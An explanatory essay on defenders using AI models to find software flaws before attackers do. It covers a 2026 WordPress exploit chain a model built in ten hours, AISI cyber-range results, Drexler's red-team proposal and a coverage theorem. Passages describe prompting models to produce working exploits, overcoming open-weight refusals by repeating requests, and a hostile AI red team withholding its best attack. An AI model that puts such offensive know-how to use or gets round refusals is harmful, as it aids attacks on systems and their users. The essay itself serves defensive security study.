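# Defenders Who Search Their Own Systems for Flaws Before Attackers Do

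## Searching one's own systems: terms and the origin of the proposal

Nearly every large computer system contains flaws, which security engineers usually call vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a weakness in code, configuration or procedure that lets someone do what the system's owners meant to prevent. Attackers look for these flaws, and defenders have long looked for them too, so that they can fix them before anyone uses them. A newer idea is to have AI systems do the searching, using systems as capable as anything the attacker has. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019) proposed an ambitious version, in which such searches would help make the world safe even if it contained hostile superintelligent machines. By 2026 a more modest version was in use in software security, where AI systems were finding serious flaws in some of the most heavily checked programs.

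### One flaw, from search to repair

In July 2026 Adam Kues, a researcher at the security firm Searchlight Cyber, had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, search the source code of WordPress, the publishing software behind roughly a third of the web. WordPress had gone almost a decade without a flaw that let a stranger run commands on a site's server, which is called remote code execution (RCE). Kues describes the search in the firm's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026). He told the model that such a flaw existed, though he did not know whether one did, and asked for the complete chain of steps needed to exploit it. Up to four copies of the model could work at once. They had to start from very different approaches, keep a record of what they had tried, drop any approach that stalled, and double-check each concrete find.

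Reading the code revealed an inconsistency in how WordPress handles bundles of requests. The software checks every request in a bundle before carrying any of them out, and it keeps two lists whose entries should match by position. A certain kind of malformed request added an entry to only one list, so WordPress would check later requests against one set of rules and carry them out under another. The model's hypothesis was that an outsider could use this mismatch to insert unchecked text into a database query.

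Kues did not quite believe it, so he installed a standard copy of WordPress on a remote server and asked the model to steal the administrator's email address. That took a couple of minutes. He then asked whether reading the database could lead to full control of the site, and about four hours later the model had found a way. The exploit, meaning a working method of using a flaw, took just over ten hours in total and used about $25 worth of a monthly subscription. According to Kues's title, brokers buy such an exploit for $500,000. Kues spent the next day working out how it worked, and writes that understanding it took far longer than the model had needed to produce it.

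That day of untangling was already part of remediation, which means checking a flaw once it is found, fixing it, and testing, releasing and installing the fix on running systems. The WordPress project released its fix on July 17 and turned on forced automatic updates for the affected versions. WordPress (2026) credits Kues with the full chain and a separate team of three with only the database flaw. According to Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026), the first suspicious probes reached the firm's firewalls at 23:29 UTC that evening, and the first clear attempt to inject database commands came thirteen minutes later. Searchlight had held back its technical details, so the senders had probably worked from the fix. Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026) reports that mass attacks had begun by July 19. In mid-August about 18 percent of the affected sites in one survey still lacked the fix, according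 to the hosting company Falcon Internet, which cites a dashboard run by the security firm Defiant.

An n-day is a publicly known flaw, usually with a fix available, that attackers can still exploit on systems whose owners have not updated. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, call the patch "a roadmap to the bug" because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what changed. A zero-day, in the strict sense, is a flaw that attackers already use when it becomes publicly known, but some writers use the term more loosely. Carlini and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, apply it to any previously undiscovered flaw, and Searchlight Cyber applies it to the WordPress flaw, although its own timeline puts the first attacks after the fix. A few months earlier, Searchlight Cyber's researchers, working with AI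 models, found several critical flaws in cPanel, a platform behind millions of websites and mailboxes. They then learned that attackers had been exploiting one of them for two months, which made it a zero-day in the strict sense.

Kues broke into a site that he had set up himself. Red-teaming is the practice of attacking one's own organisation's systems, with permission, to learn where they fail. A red team usually begins by mapping the attack surface, which is all the points and methods through which someone could attack the system. For WordPress, that includes everything an anonymous visitor can send to a site. When Anthropic searched the Firefox browser in early 2026, it began with the JavaScript engine, the component that runs programs embedded in web pages. Those programs are untrusted and can come from any site a user visits, so the engine's attack surface is wide.

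The Firefox search also shows in more detail how people check a flaw and its fix. After twenty minutes, Anthropic's model, Claude Opus 4.6, reported a memory flaw. One researcher reproduced it on a separate machine with the latest Firefox release, two more confirmed it, and the team filed a report with Mozilla, Firefox's developer, along with a patch the model had proposed. By then the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the program. Anthropic recommends testing fixes automatically in two ways, by trying to trigger the old flaw again and by running the program's test suite to see whether the fix has broken anything else. Anthropic doesn't consider a patch ready just because it passes these tests, and it advises maintainers to review the patch as they would any outsider's. Most of the fixes reached users in Firefox 148.

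### Older ways of searching

Before language models, defenders had three main methods, each with gaps. The oldest is manual review, in which experts read the code. It can catch almost anything an expert can understand, but it is slow and expensive. In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab spent two months auditing PHP, the programming language WordPress is written in. The budget did not cover the whole codebase, so the auditors focused on the most critical components, according to The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025).

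Fuzzing uses a program, called a fuzzer, in place of an expert. The fuzzer feeds the software millions of randomly generated inputs and checks for crashes. This works very well for some kinds of flaw and badly for others. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw that fuzzing missed in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service uses. FFmpeg splits each frame of a video into numbered slices and reserves the number 65,535 to mean "no slice here". Real frames have only a handful of slices, but if someone builds a frame with 65,536, one slice gets the reserved number and the program writes outside the memory it should use. Random generation is unlikely to produce such a frame. The underlying mistake dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a security flaw. Every fuzzer and human reviewer missed it until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found it. Anthropic picked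 this example to present its own model, and the researchers think the flaw would be hard to exploit. Still, FFmpeg is among the most thoroughly tested programs in the world, so it is hard to blame neglect for the sixteen years the flaw went unnoticed.

Fuzzers also depend on a visible sign of failure, which many flaws don't give. Carlini and colleagues describe logic bugs, where the code does something other than what its designers required without causing any fault that a tool could flag. The mismatch between WordPress's two lists was a bug of this kind, and the software kept running and returned an answer despite it.

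In a bug bounty, the owner of a system, or a third party, pays independent researchers for reporting flaws within a stated scope. Wordfence (2026) runs such a programme for WordPress software. According to Pantheon's *WordPress 7.0.2 Security Release now available* (2026), Kues's report went in through WordPress's own portal on HackerOne, a company that manages these programmes. Bounties make the search more varied, since people with different habits look in different places, but they give the owner little control over where researchers look. They also compete with brokers who may pay far more.

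A language-model agent, meaning a model that can run programs and act on the results, combines a reviewer's reading with a fuzzer's testing. Carlini and colleagues place a program and its source code in a container, an environment cut off from the internet, and ask the model, in a one-paragraph prompt, to find a flaw. The model reads the code, identifies a possible flaw and runs the program to check it, repeating these steps as needed. It then either reports that it found nothing or writes up the flaw with a working demonstration. To keep hundreds of copies from finding the same flaw, the researchers give each copy a different file, starting with those the model has ranked most likely to contain something interesting. Another copy then screens out reports of trivial flaws.

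Unlike a fuzzer, the model can infer that a login function should admit only authorised users and notice when it does not. It can also examine more code. Carlini and colleagues found a seventeen-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that gave an outsider full control of a server, and they conclude that a model can go through files that people would skip because they assume someone has already checked them. A separate tool can automatically confirm that a memory error is real, but nothing comparable exists for logic bugs, so people have to do more of the checking.

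Anthropic judged the model so strong that it first released it only to selected companies and open-source developers, under the name Project Glasswing. Other firms' models soon found similarly serious flaws. In October 2026 PHP shipped emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* (2026) credits Calif, OpenAI and the security firm Wiz with finding them. OpenAI says AI found them before attackers did, according to Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026).

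### Superpowers and supercapabilities

Drexler had in mind something much broader than finding a single flaw before an attacker does. His report, written at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, responds to a worry that the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom lists "cognitive superpowers" that a superintelligent machine might have, including hacking, strategic planning, technology development and social manipulation. A machine with one or more of these could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

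Drexler's reply starts from Bostrom's definition, under which an agent has a superpower only if its ability in an area substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. At most one agent can therefore hold a given superpower at a time. Drexler introduces the term "supercapability" for an ability that is enormous by present standards, regardless of who else has it. Superintelligence brings supercapabilities more or less by definition. A superpower requires a supercapability that nobody else comes close to matching, and whether anyone gains such a lead depends on events and on people's choices.

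The WordPress case fits the distinction fairly well. By the standards of 2019, finding and exploiting such a flaw in ten hours for $25 is a supercapability. It would have been a superpower only if Kues alone had it, but two other security groups, Calif and Hacktron, reproduced the full chain over the weekend after the fix came out. Their task was easier than his because they had the patch to guide them. But Searchlight Cyber itself concludes that the same workflow is open to criminal groups and state hackers.

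### The prepared world

Drexler's main claim is that a world that had prepared well enough could contain superintelligent agents whose goals conflict with human ones without those agents being able to take it over. His argument depends heavily on timing, because he expects highly capable AI to arrive first as services that carry out particular tasks, before anyone builds a self-directed agent of the same strength. If so, people will have a period with very strong tools and no machine opponent, which they can spend building defences. He calls this unopposed preparation, and he assumes that a civilisation facing such a threat could mobilise enormous resources for it.

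The preparation begins with a design competition. AI systems on a red team look for ways to attack, AI systems on a blue team design defences, and the two teams compete in physical simulations. Drexler wants the exercises to favour the attacker in quality and the defender in quantity. An exercise might grant the red team a weapon that nobody has built and assume that it works, while allowing the blue team arbitrarily more equipment and computing power.

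The exercise's two biases, assuming a cleverer attacker and giving the defenders more resources, have different purposes. Nobody can know in advance how clever a real attacker will be, so it makes sense to overestimate. But people can arrange how much equipment each side has if they start early. A defence that wins the exercise with a hundredfold advantage in resources is therefore useful only if the defenders then acquire that advantage. The next step is to deploy security systems built to the designs that survived, with more than adequate resources, before the threat exists.

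Two continuing tasks complete the plan. The first is surveillance of physical capabilities, because the defenders need a reliable upper limit on what any untrusted actor could physically do. The second is using security measures to prevent threats within that limit. Drexler notes that crude measures might require harsh interventions or tight restrictions on what people may own, while well-designed ones could presumably be milder. He says little about hacking in particular, except that some operating systems already come with mathematical proofs of their security.

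Drexler concedes that the competition would require a good approximation to what Bostrom calls technological completion, at least at the level of designs. The red team would have to explore, on paper, nearly everything that technology could ever make possible. This is an extraordinary requirement, and the whole plan depends on meeting it, because there would be no tested defence against an attack that no one thought of in the exercise.

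A superintelligent red team with hostile aims might keep its best attack to itself. Drexler addresses this problem in another section of the same report, which he reprinted with comments in a 2025 essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He proposes using many systems that differ in training and purpose, restricting communication between them, and rewarding some of them for exposing the others' mistakes. Collusion then fails as soon as one participant defects. In the essay, he also argues that defence is necessary even if researchers learn to build well-behaved AI, because careless or malicious people could still build something dangerous. In a note, he describes the exercises as "wargames in boxed simulators", with some systems looking for destructive strategies while competing systems look for ways to thwart them.

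Drexler describes the plan as an abstract sketch and acknowledges how much is missing. He sets aside human perceptions, preferences and choices at the outset. He does not say who would run the surveillance, under what law, or how different legal orders could coexist under one system of protection. Nor does he explain how the world would reach this arrangement, beyond observing that powerful and risk-averse actors would have to see their interests as sufficiently aligned. The plan also contains no test for when the red team has searched enough.

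### Set tasks against an open-ended opponent

The last of these gaps matters more because of the kind of AI that Drexler wants to use. His report favours systems that perform limited tasks over agents that pursue their own goals, and his proposal for defensive search does the same. A bounded search system looks for flaws within a set task, scope, time and set of permissions. Kues's instructions, for example, named the program to search and the folder where the model could place related code. They set a minimum of six hours, barred internet use except to fetch that code, and counted the search as a success only if the model read a particular file on the server. Such limits keep a search on target and make its results easier to check, but they also have drawbacks, which depend on what they exclude.

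An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes method in response. The people who probed WordPress sites on the evening of July 17 were probably adapting to the fix itself. Such an attacker has no assigned scope. If attacking the code fails, the attacker can look for an old plugin, a reused password or an employee who answers a convincing email, in any order, and stop at the first that works.

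The proposal pits a defender who runs set tasks against an opponent who may try anything, so it can succeed only if someone chooses tasks that together cover the places the opponent will attack. Searchlight Cyber's search of WordPress was as good as any that a defender had published by then, but spending more hours on it would not have uncovered the flaw in cPanel that attackers had already been using for two months.

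## The argument from equal access, premise by premise

To break in, an attacker needs a flaw that the defender has missed or left open. The case for defensive search is that a defender with equally good tools can make sure there is no such flaw for the attacker to find. Written out, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Defenders have search systems at least as good as the attacker's.
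2. Defenders use them first.
3. The defenders' search finds whatever the attacker's search would find.
4. Defenders close the flaws they find before anyone uses them.
5. New flaws do not appear faster than defenders close old ones.

Conclusion: the attacker's search comes up empty.

The argument allows a program to have any number of remaining flaws, as long as the attacker's search would miss them too. Coverage, the share of exploitable flaws that the defender has found and closed, can therefore be well below 100 percent. But falling slightly short of the premises can still leave a program open to attack. If the attacker's search would find twenty flaws, and the defender finds eighteen of them and closes seventeen in time, the attacker can still use three. The defender has a little room for error because some attacks need several steps in a row, as taking full control of WordPress did, and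 blocking one step can stop the whole attack.

The argument includes premise 5 because software keeps changing. Murphy and Stone (2025) point out in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that new features, vendor changes and even security fixes can introduce flaws. Strictly, the premise only keeps the backlog from growing. For the attacker's search to always find nothing, the defender must also find and fix each new flaw before anyone exploits it.

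Evidence from searches and repairs, most of it from 2026, bears on premises 3 to 5. Premises 1 and 2 depend on who has which tools and when. They are hard to judge as worded, because "defenders" could mean either the few companies that write widely used software or everyone who runs a computer.

### Where defenders start ahead

Equal access means that defenders can use search systems as capable as the attacker's. There are some reasons to think defenders would do better than attackers with the same tools.

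One advantage defenders have is access to the source code. The owner of a proprietary program can give a model the code, the design documents and a running copy, while an outsider usually has only the finished program and must reverse-engineer it. Models can do that too, so the owner mainly saves time and money. The advantage disappears for open-source software such as WordPress or FreeBSD, since anyone can read the code. It is probably largest for a company's internal software and network settings, which outsiders have never seen.

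A single search also works against every attacker at once. If fifty criminal groups want a way into the same product, each has to run its own search or buy the result. The maker can search once, and each repair closes that flaw to all fifty. Users of shared software can also split the cost of a search, which may be as low as the $25 spent on Kues's. But everyone benefits whether or not they paid, so each user has a reason to wait for someone else to do it. Murphy and Stone note that some large technology firms run research programmes to find and fix flaws in other companies' software, which partly solves this problem. Attackers also benefit from scale, because one WordPress exploit works on every site that has not updated.

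Makers can also search before release. Murphy and Stone cite a flaw in SQLite, a database program, that human reviewers had missed. Google found it with AI and fixed it before the faulty code reached the public. Searching at that stage comes close to satisfying premise 2 without a race against attackers.

Finally, defenders don't need secrecy. They can buy access to a model under their own names, run noisy tests on their own networks and ask colleagues for help, while attackers have to avoid detection and may go to prison. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collects nine arguments for a defensive advantage in cyber conflict and nine for an offensive one. The relevant defensive arguments include that defenders decide how their networks are laid out, can observe what happens on them, and outnumber attackers. Lohn doesn't think the arguments add up to a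 single verdict, and expects AI to help defenders in some respects and hurt them in others. One possible harm is that defenders act on live systems, where a bad repair can cause the outage they wanted to prevent. A British official makes this point in Martin (2026), *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

### Which defenders have the tools

Drexler imagined a civilisation defending itself as a whole. Murphy and Stone divide actual defenders into two groups. Leading-edge organisations invest heavily in security and can change their systems quickly. Trailing-edge organisations rely on old software, have few security staff and are slow to install fixes. According to UK government figures from 2025 that they cite, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Forty percent had adopted two-factor authentication, which asks for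 a second proof of identity besides the password, and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year. A strong search system alone would do little for a trailing-edge firm, because someone has to run it, read its reports and decide what to change.

Murphy and Stone think this neglect used to make some economic sense. Attacks needed scarce skilled people, so many firms could expect to be left alone. An attack pays when pV > c, where p is the chance of success, V is the attacker's gain and c is the cost of an attempt. AI lowers c. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has models attack simulated company networks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of one long attempt with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about $85. If one attempt in ten succeeded, an attacker would break even by gaining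 $850 from each success. This is only an illustration, since it leaves out the risk of arrest and the cost of first getting into the network, and Opus 4.6 never completed AISI's main test network. Still, a firm that relied on being too small to attack is losing that protection.

Some systems have nobody to fix the flaws a search finds. A router whose maker has gone out of business won't get a fix, and an open-source library may depend on one volunteer who has lost interest. Anyone, including attackers, can use a model to search the library's code. Better search tools make such systems less safe unless someone takes over the repairs.

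Other defenders have the skills but can't make full use of the best tools. AI companies train their models to refuse requests that would help an attacker, and a defender's request can look much the same. Kues, for example, asked for a working attack on WordPress. OpenAI reports that its newer model Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refuses a broader range of potentially risky security work for accounts that OpenAI judges to be higher-risk. An independent researcher with a new account and a strong interest in exploits might well end up in that group.

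Attackers can avoid most refusals by using an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. AISI found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but that repeating the request a few times overcame the refusal. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, with AISI and found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or attacks. Refusals can therefore hinder a law-abiding researcher more than a criminal who runs an open model on a rented server. But they also make it harder for the criminal to use the strongest commercial models.

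Attackers may also have models that nobody else knows about. According to *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American consultancy Booz Allen, suspected Chinese state actors had reportedly used autonomous attack systems against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August. Outsiders can test the models that companies release, but not a model that an intelligence service has built for itself or secretly stolen from a company, so defenders could believe premise 1 when it is false. Booz Allen also warns against judging models in isolation, because an attacker combines a model with tools and a harness, the software that directs the model and lets it run programs. Two sides with the same model can therefore have search systems of quite different strength.

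Vetted access is meant to solve the problem of refusals. The company checks who users are and what they want to do, then lifts some of the limits. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak are examples. Vetting suits the maintainer of a well-known program better than an unknown researcher, and firms left outside have to wait for others to pass on fixes. Access can also leak to attackers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November 2026 that attackers were combining ready-made hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. An API is the channel through which outside programs use a company's model.

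Some companies could also give poorer defenders free credits for their models. This would help a volunteer project that wants to run hundreds of searches. But if a serious search can cost $25 or $85, a shortage of people who can check the reports and write the fixes is probably a bigger obstacle than price for most organisations.

Repairs by the makers of shared software, called upstream fixes, go further. A small firm does not need to search its operating system, browser and payroll program for flaws if their makers do. Premise 1 then has to hold only for whoever maintains the code. Such repairs are now happening on a large scale. In *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), NCSC chief executive Richard Horne describes major technology providers fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core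 of the Linux operating system, had patched more than a thousand in one month.

Upstream fixes reach only shared code, though. Murphy and Stone note that even companies that host their services with Google often have enough software and infrastructure of their own to need separate investment in security. Each organisation is also responsible for its own passwords, permissions and settings. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses in the recent AI-assisted attacks was new, so better basic maintenance might have done more against those attacks than a better search for unknown flaws. Premise 1 is therefore plausible for the makers of widely used software, at least against attackers who use models that outsiders can test, but doubtful for many of the organisations that run that software.

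### How long a head start lasts

Even a defender with excellent tools needs time to use them. A head start is the time during which defenders can use a search system that attackers do not yet have. Drexler's period of unopposed preparation would be a head start. Anthropic created a much smaller one in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. AISI's tests roughly show how soon other models caught up.

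AISI's test network, The Last Ones, is a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks). The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and passes through about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 steps.

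The model began with access to the network, and the designers had deliberately put a route through it. There were no security staff or defensive tools, and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once inside, but says it can't tell how the model would do against well-defended ones. The test also measures the head start that matters here imperfectly, because moving through a network is only partly the same skill as finding new flaws in code.

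The results also depend on how much computing the tester pays for. Each attempt could use 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos was still improving at that limit, and AISI expects that it would do better with more. LLM Pentest Papers, an online collection of research summaries, describes an earlier AISI study of seven models from August 2024 to February 2026. In that study, performance rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens and had not levelled off at 100 million. As a simple model, let s be the number of steps completed and N the number of tokens:

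s = a + b log₁₀ N

Here a and b are constants for a given AI model, and b is the number of extra steps it completes when the budget grows tenfold. If two AI models have the same b and one is d steps behind, the trailing model can catch up by using 10^(d/b) times as many tokens. For example, if b is four, a model four steps behind would need a billion tokens to match what the other does with 100 million.

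A rich attacker could therefore shorten a head start by buying more tokens. But extra tokens may not help much with certain steps that even the strongest models in the study had trouble with, such as relaying captured Windows login data to another machine. Defenders can buy more tokens too, so two sides with equal access to a model may still be unequal if one has far more money. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI found that without a token limit, success rates would be too high for it to calculate reliable "time horizons". A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate.

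At the standard limit of 100 million tokens, models from the first half of 2026 and July did as follows on The Last Ones, according to AISI, CAISI and, for GPT-5.5, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*:

| Model | Released or announced | Access | Average steps, of 32 | Attempts completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Closed | 16 | 0 of 10 |
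| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Closed, selected partners | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Closed | — | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Open-weight | 11 | — |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Open-weight | 17 | 1 of 10 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos's first result almost at once. AISI reports that a newer version of Mythos then completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. But by the summer the public had access to similar models. CAISI's assessment, first published on July 23 and updated on August 12, counts four publicly released closed models that had completed The Last Ones. The two best did so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

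Anthropic had announced Mythos on April 7. Withholding it therefore kept this level of ability out of public products for about four months at most, and probably less. After that, protection depended on the safeguards in those products. CAISI switched the safeguards off for its tests, so an ordinary user would have had to bypass them to get the same results.

Once a company releases a model's weights, it can't take them back or enforce safeguards on every copy. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, planned to release the weights by July 27, less than four months after the Mythos announcement, and TechInformed confirms that the release went ahead. Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts is hard to compare with Mythos's three because the numbers are so small. A model with a true success rate of 30 percent would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15 percent of the time. The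 average number of steps is more informative. By that measure, Kimi K3 was close to Claude Opus 4.6, a model from five months earlier, but had not caught up with Mythos.

The difference was larger on another test, ExploitBench, which gives a model known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and asks it to write exploits. The most serious outcome is an exploit that lets the attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this for none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models achieved it for 20 on average. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found a similar pattern on its long attack scenarios. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on them. Closed models solved their first scenarios in early 2026 and Kimi K3 followed a few months later, but the best closed models remained much more reliable. An attacker who needs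 only an occasional success may succeed with open models well before they fully match closed ones.

AISI's broader comparison, from shortly before Kimi K3's weights came out, found that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. A later model, GLM-5.3, trails by six to seven months according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test results into one index. So it's not clear that the gap is still shrinking.

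If AISI's estimate also held for Mythos, open-weight models would have reached Mythos's April level between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that its figures don't predict whether open models can repeat jumps as large as those of April. The NCSC observed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September and mentions open models as a cause. But those attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, so the rise doesn't show that they had anything as strong as Mythos.

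The gap can also be measured in terms of ability. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that the length of software task a model can handle had been doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024, and AISI's estimates for hacking tasks were similar. If defenders are L months ahead and the doubling time is T months, they can handle tasks 2^(L/T) times as long. With a lead of four to seven months, they can handle tasks about two to three times as long. This is a real advantage, but much smaller than the hundredfold superiority in resources that Drexler granted his defenders.

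All these figures compare only models that outsiders can test. A government with its own model, or a thief with a copy of someone else's, could be closer behind or even ahead. Defenders also have no head start on flaws that attackers have already found by other means, such as the one in cPanel, and still have to find those themselves.

### A harder network

The Last Ones soon became too easy, so AISI built a harder network called Zero Energy. It has stronger security controls and no planted route for a model to find. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026), both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

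*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in the 11 that finished. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had not previously seen models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools in its ranges. Its chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

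The result answers one of the main objections to The Last Ones, that the models only had to follow a route somebody had left for them, but it doesn't answer the others. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI had switched off the safeguards, that a setup error gave the model some help, and that no security team was watching. A real company might have noticed the intruder and removed it.

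The length of a head start depends on dates as much as on scores. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI launched it about a week later. Mythos's selected partners had months with that model while it was unavailable to the public, but defenders outside OpenAI did not get that long with GPT-6.2 Astra. Their head start lasts only as long as the safeguards hold and open-weight models remain behind. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. If open models trail it by the same four to seven months, they will reach its level between January and April 2027.

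Each new model gives defenders another chance to search before attackers do, so even a short lead could be useful if they used it every time. A browser maker that can release a fix within weeks might search, repair and search again several times in four months. But on the 2025 figures, about two-thirds of British businesses had no policy of installing updates within two weeks. Some of them may still be missing the first round of fixes when attackers get the same model.

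## Whether a search can find every flaw

If a defender found every flaw, an attacker's search would turn up nothing new, and premise 3 would hold against any attacker. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove that repeated searching can find every flaw under certain conditions. They write about AI systems, where an attack may be a prompt that gets a model to do something harmful, but the mathematics applies equally to ordinary software. The second half of the paper covers the Stackelberg game, in which an attacker sees the defences before deciding how hard to search.

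### The coverage theorem

Suppose that N different attacks could work against a system and that the defender looks for them in rounds. Majumdar and Chavan assume the following:

- In every round, the search has a chance of at least ε of finding each attack that still works, whatever happened in earlier rounds.
- The defender repairs every attack the search finds before the next round begins.
- No later change undoes a repair.

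Under these conditions, the probability that any attack still works after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)^t. The proof is short:

1. Follow a single attack. If it still works at the start of a round, the search finds it with a chance of at least ε and the defender repairs it. The chance that it survives the round is therefore at most 1 − ε.
2. This limit holds whatever happened before, so the chance that the attack survives t rounds is at most (1 − ε)^t. The rounds do not have to be independent of one another.
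3. The chance that at least one of the N attacks survives cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, which is at most N(1 − ε)^t.

As t grows, this shrinks towards zero, so the search eventually finds everything with probability 1. Majumdar and Chavan also checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

"Eventually" can be a long time. To be 95 percent sure of having finished, the defender needs N(1 − ε)^t to be at most 0.05. Since 1 − ε is never larger than e^(−ε), it is enough to run

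t = ln(N/0.05) / ε

rounds. With 1,000 attacks and ε = 0.01, that comes to 991 rounds. With ε = 0.001, it comes to 9,904. (Solving the original inequality directly saves five rounds in each case.) The number of attacks matters much less, because it enters only through a logarithm: a million attacks at ε = 0.01 would take 1,682 rounds. A defender can be badly wrong about N without much harm, but an error in ε changes the answer in proportion.

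But ε and N are connected. A search with a 1 percent chance per round of finding each of a million attacks would find 10,000 in its first round, on average. If the defender's staff can check only ten reports per round, ε cannot exceed 10/N while all N attacks remain open. When N is large, the search therefore cannot achieve the short times in the example.

One way around this is to count flaws instead of attacks. Majumdar and Chavan consider repairs that each stop a whole family of related attacks. Suppose each round picks one of 1,000 attacks at random, and each repair closes only the attack that was picked. When k attacks remain open, finding one of them takes 1,000/k rounds on average, so finding all 1,000 takes about 7,485 rounds. If the attacks fall into 50 families of 20, and one repair closes a family, the total drops to about 225 rounds. In software, one repair often closes many attacks.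 For example, a single fix stopped the endless variety of malformed requests that could exploit the mismatch between WordPress's two lists.

### Failed repairs and fading attention

The theorem still holds if some repairs fail. If each repair works with probability r, the chance of closing an open attack in a round falls from ε to εr, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of AI in vulnerability research, cite a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7 percent failed to remove the flaw completely. With r = 0.93, the 991 rounds become 1,065. The increase is small only if the defender keeps searching for flaws that are supposedly fixed. If the defender never tests for a flaw again after a bad fix, ε for that flaw drops to zero.

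Repairs that later changes undo are harder to allow for. The old mistake in FFmpeg, for example, became dangerous only when someone rewrote the code. A defender who checked the code before the rewrite would have been right to pass it, but would have needed to check it again afterwards. In AI systems, further training can weaken safeguards from earlier training, so Majumdar and Chavan insist that defenders check old protections after every update.

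The chance of finding a flaw can also fall over time, rather than staying above a fixed ε, as long as the chances from all the rounds add up to infinity. Suppose that, from round 2 onwards, the chance of finding a certain flaw in round t is 1/t. The probability that the flaw is still there after round n is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ and so on, which equals 1/n and goes to zero. If the chance is 1/t² instead, the product never falls below one half, so half the time nobody ever finds the flaw, even though every round has some chance of finding it. An organisation that pays for a thorough audit once and then loses interest could easily be in this position. Majumdar and Chavan make a similar point about companies that own a good search method and rarely use it.

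### Systems that keep growing

So far N has been fixed, but most software grows. Majumdar and Chavan also have a result for this case, and their main example is AI models that accept longer and longer inputs. If every attack has a positive chance of being found in each round after it first becomes possible, then with probability 1 the defender eventually closes each one, though there may still be an open attack at every moment.

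Both can be true if, for example, a company's update introduces a new flaw every Monday and the company closes each flaw on the Friday of the following week. No flaw lasts longer than twelve days, but the system always has at least one. Similarly, Majumdar and Chavan show that the defender eventually closes every attack that was possible at any given stage of the system's growth, though the system may have grown further by then.

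The size of the permanent backlog follows from the same reasoning as the theorem. If k new flaws arrive per round and the search finds each open one with chance ε, a flaw that arrived j rounds ago is still open with probability (1 − ε)^j. Adding this up over all past rounds gives an average of k/ε open flaws. If one flaw arrives every ten rounds and ε is 0.01, ten are open on average, even if the defender cleaned up all the old code long ago.

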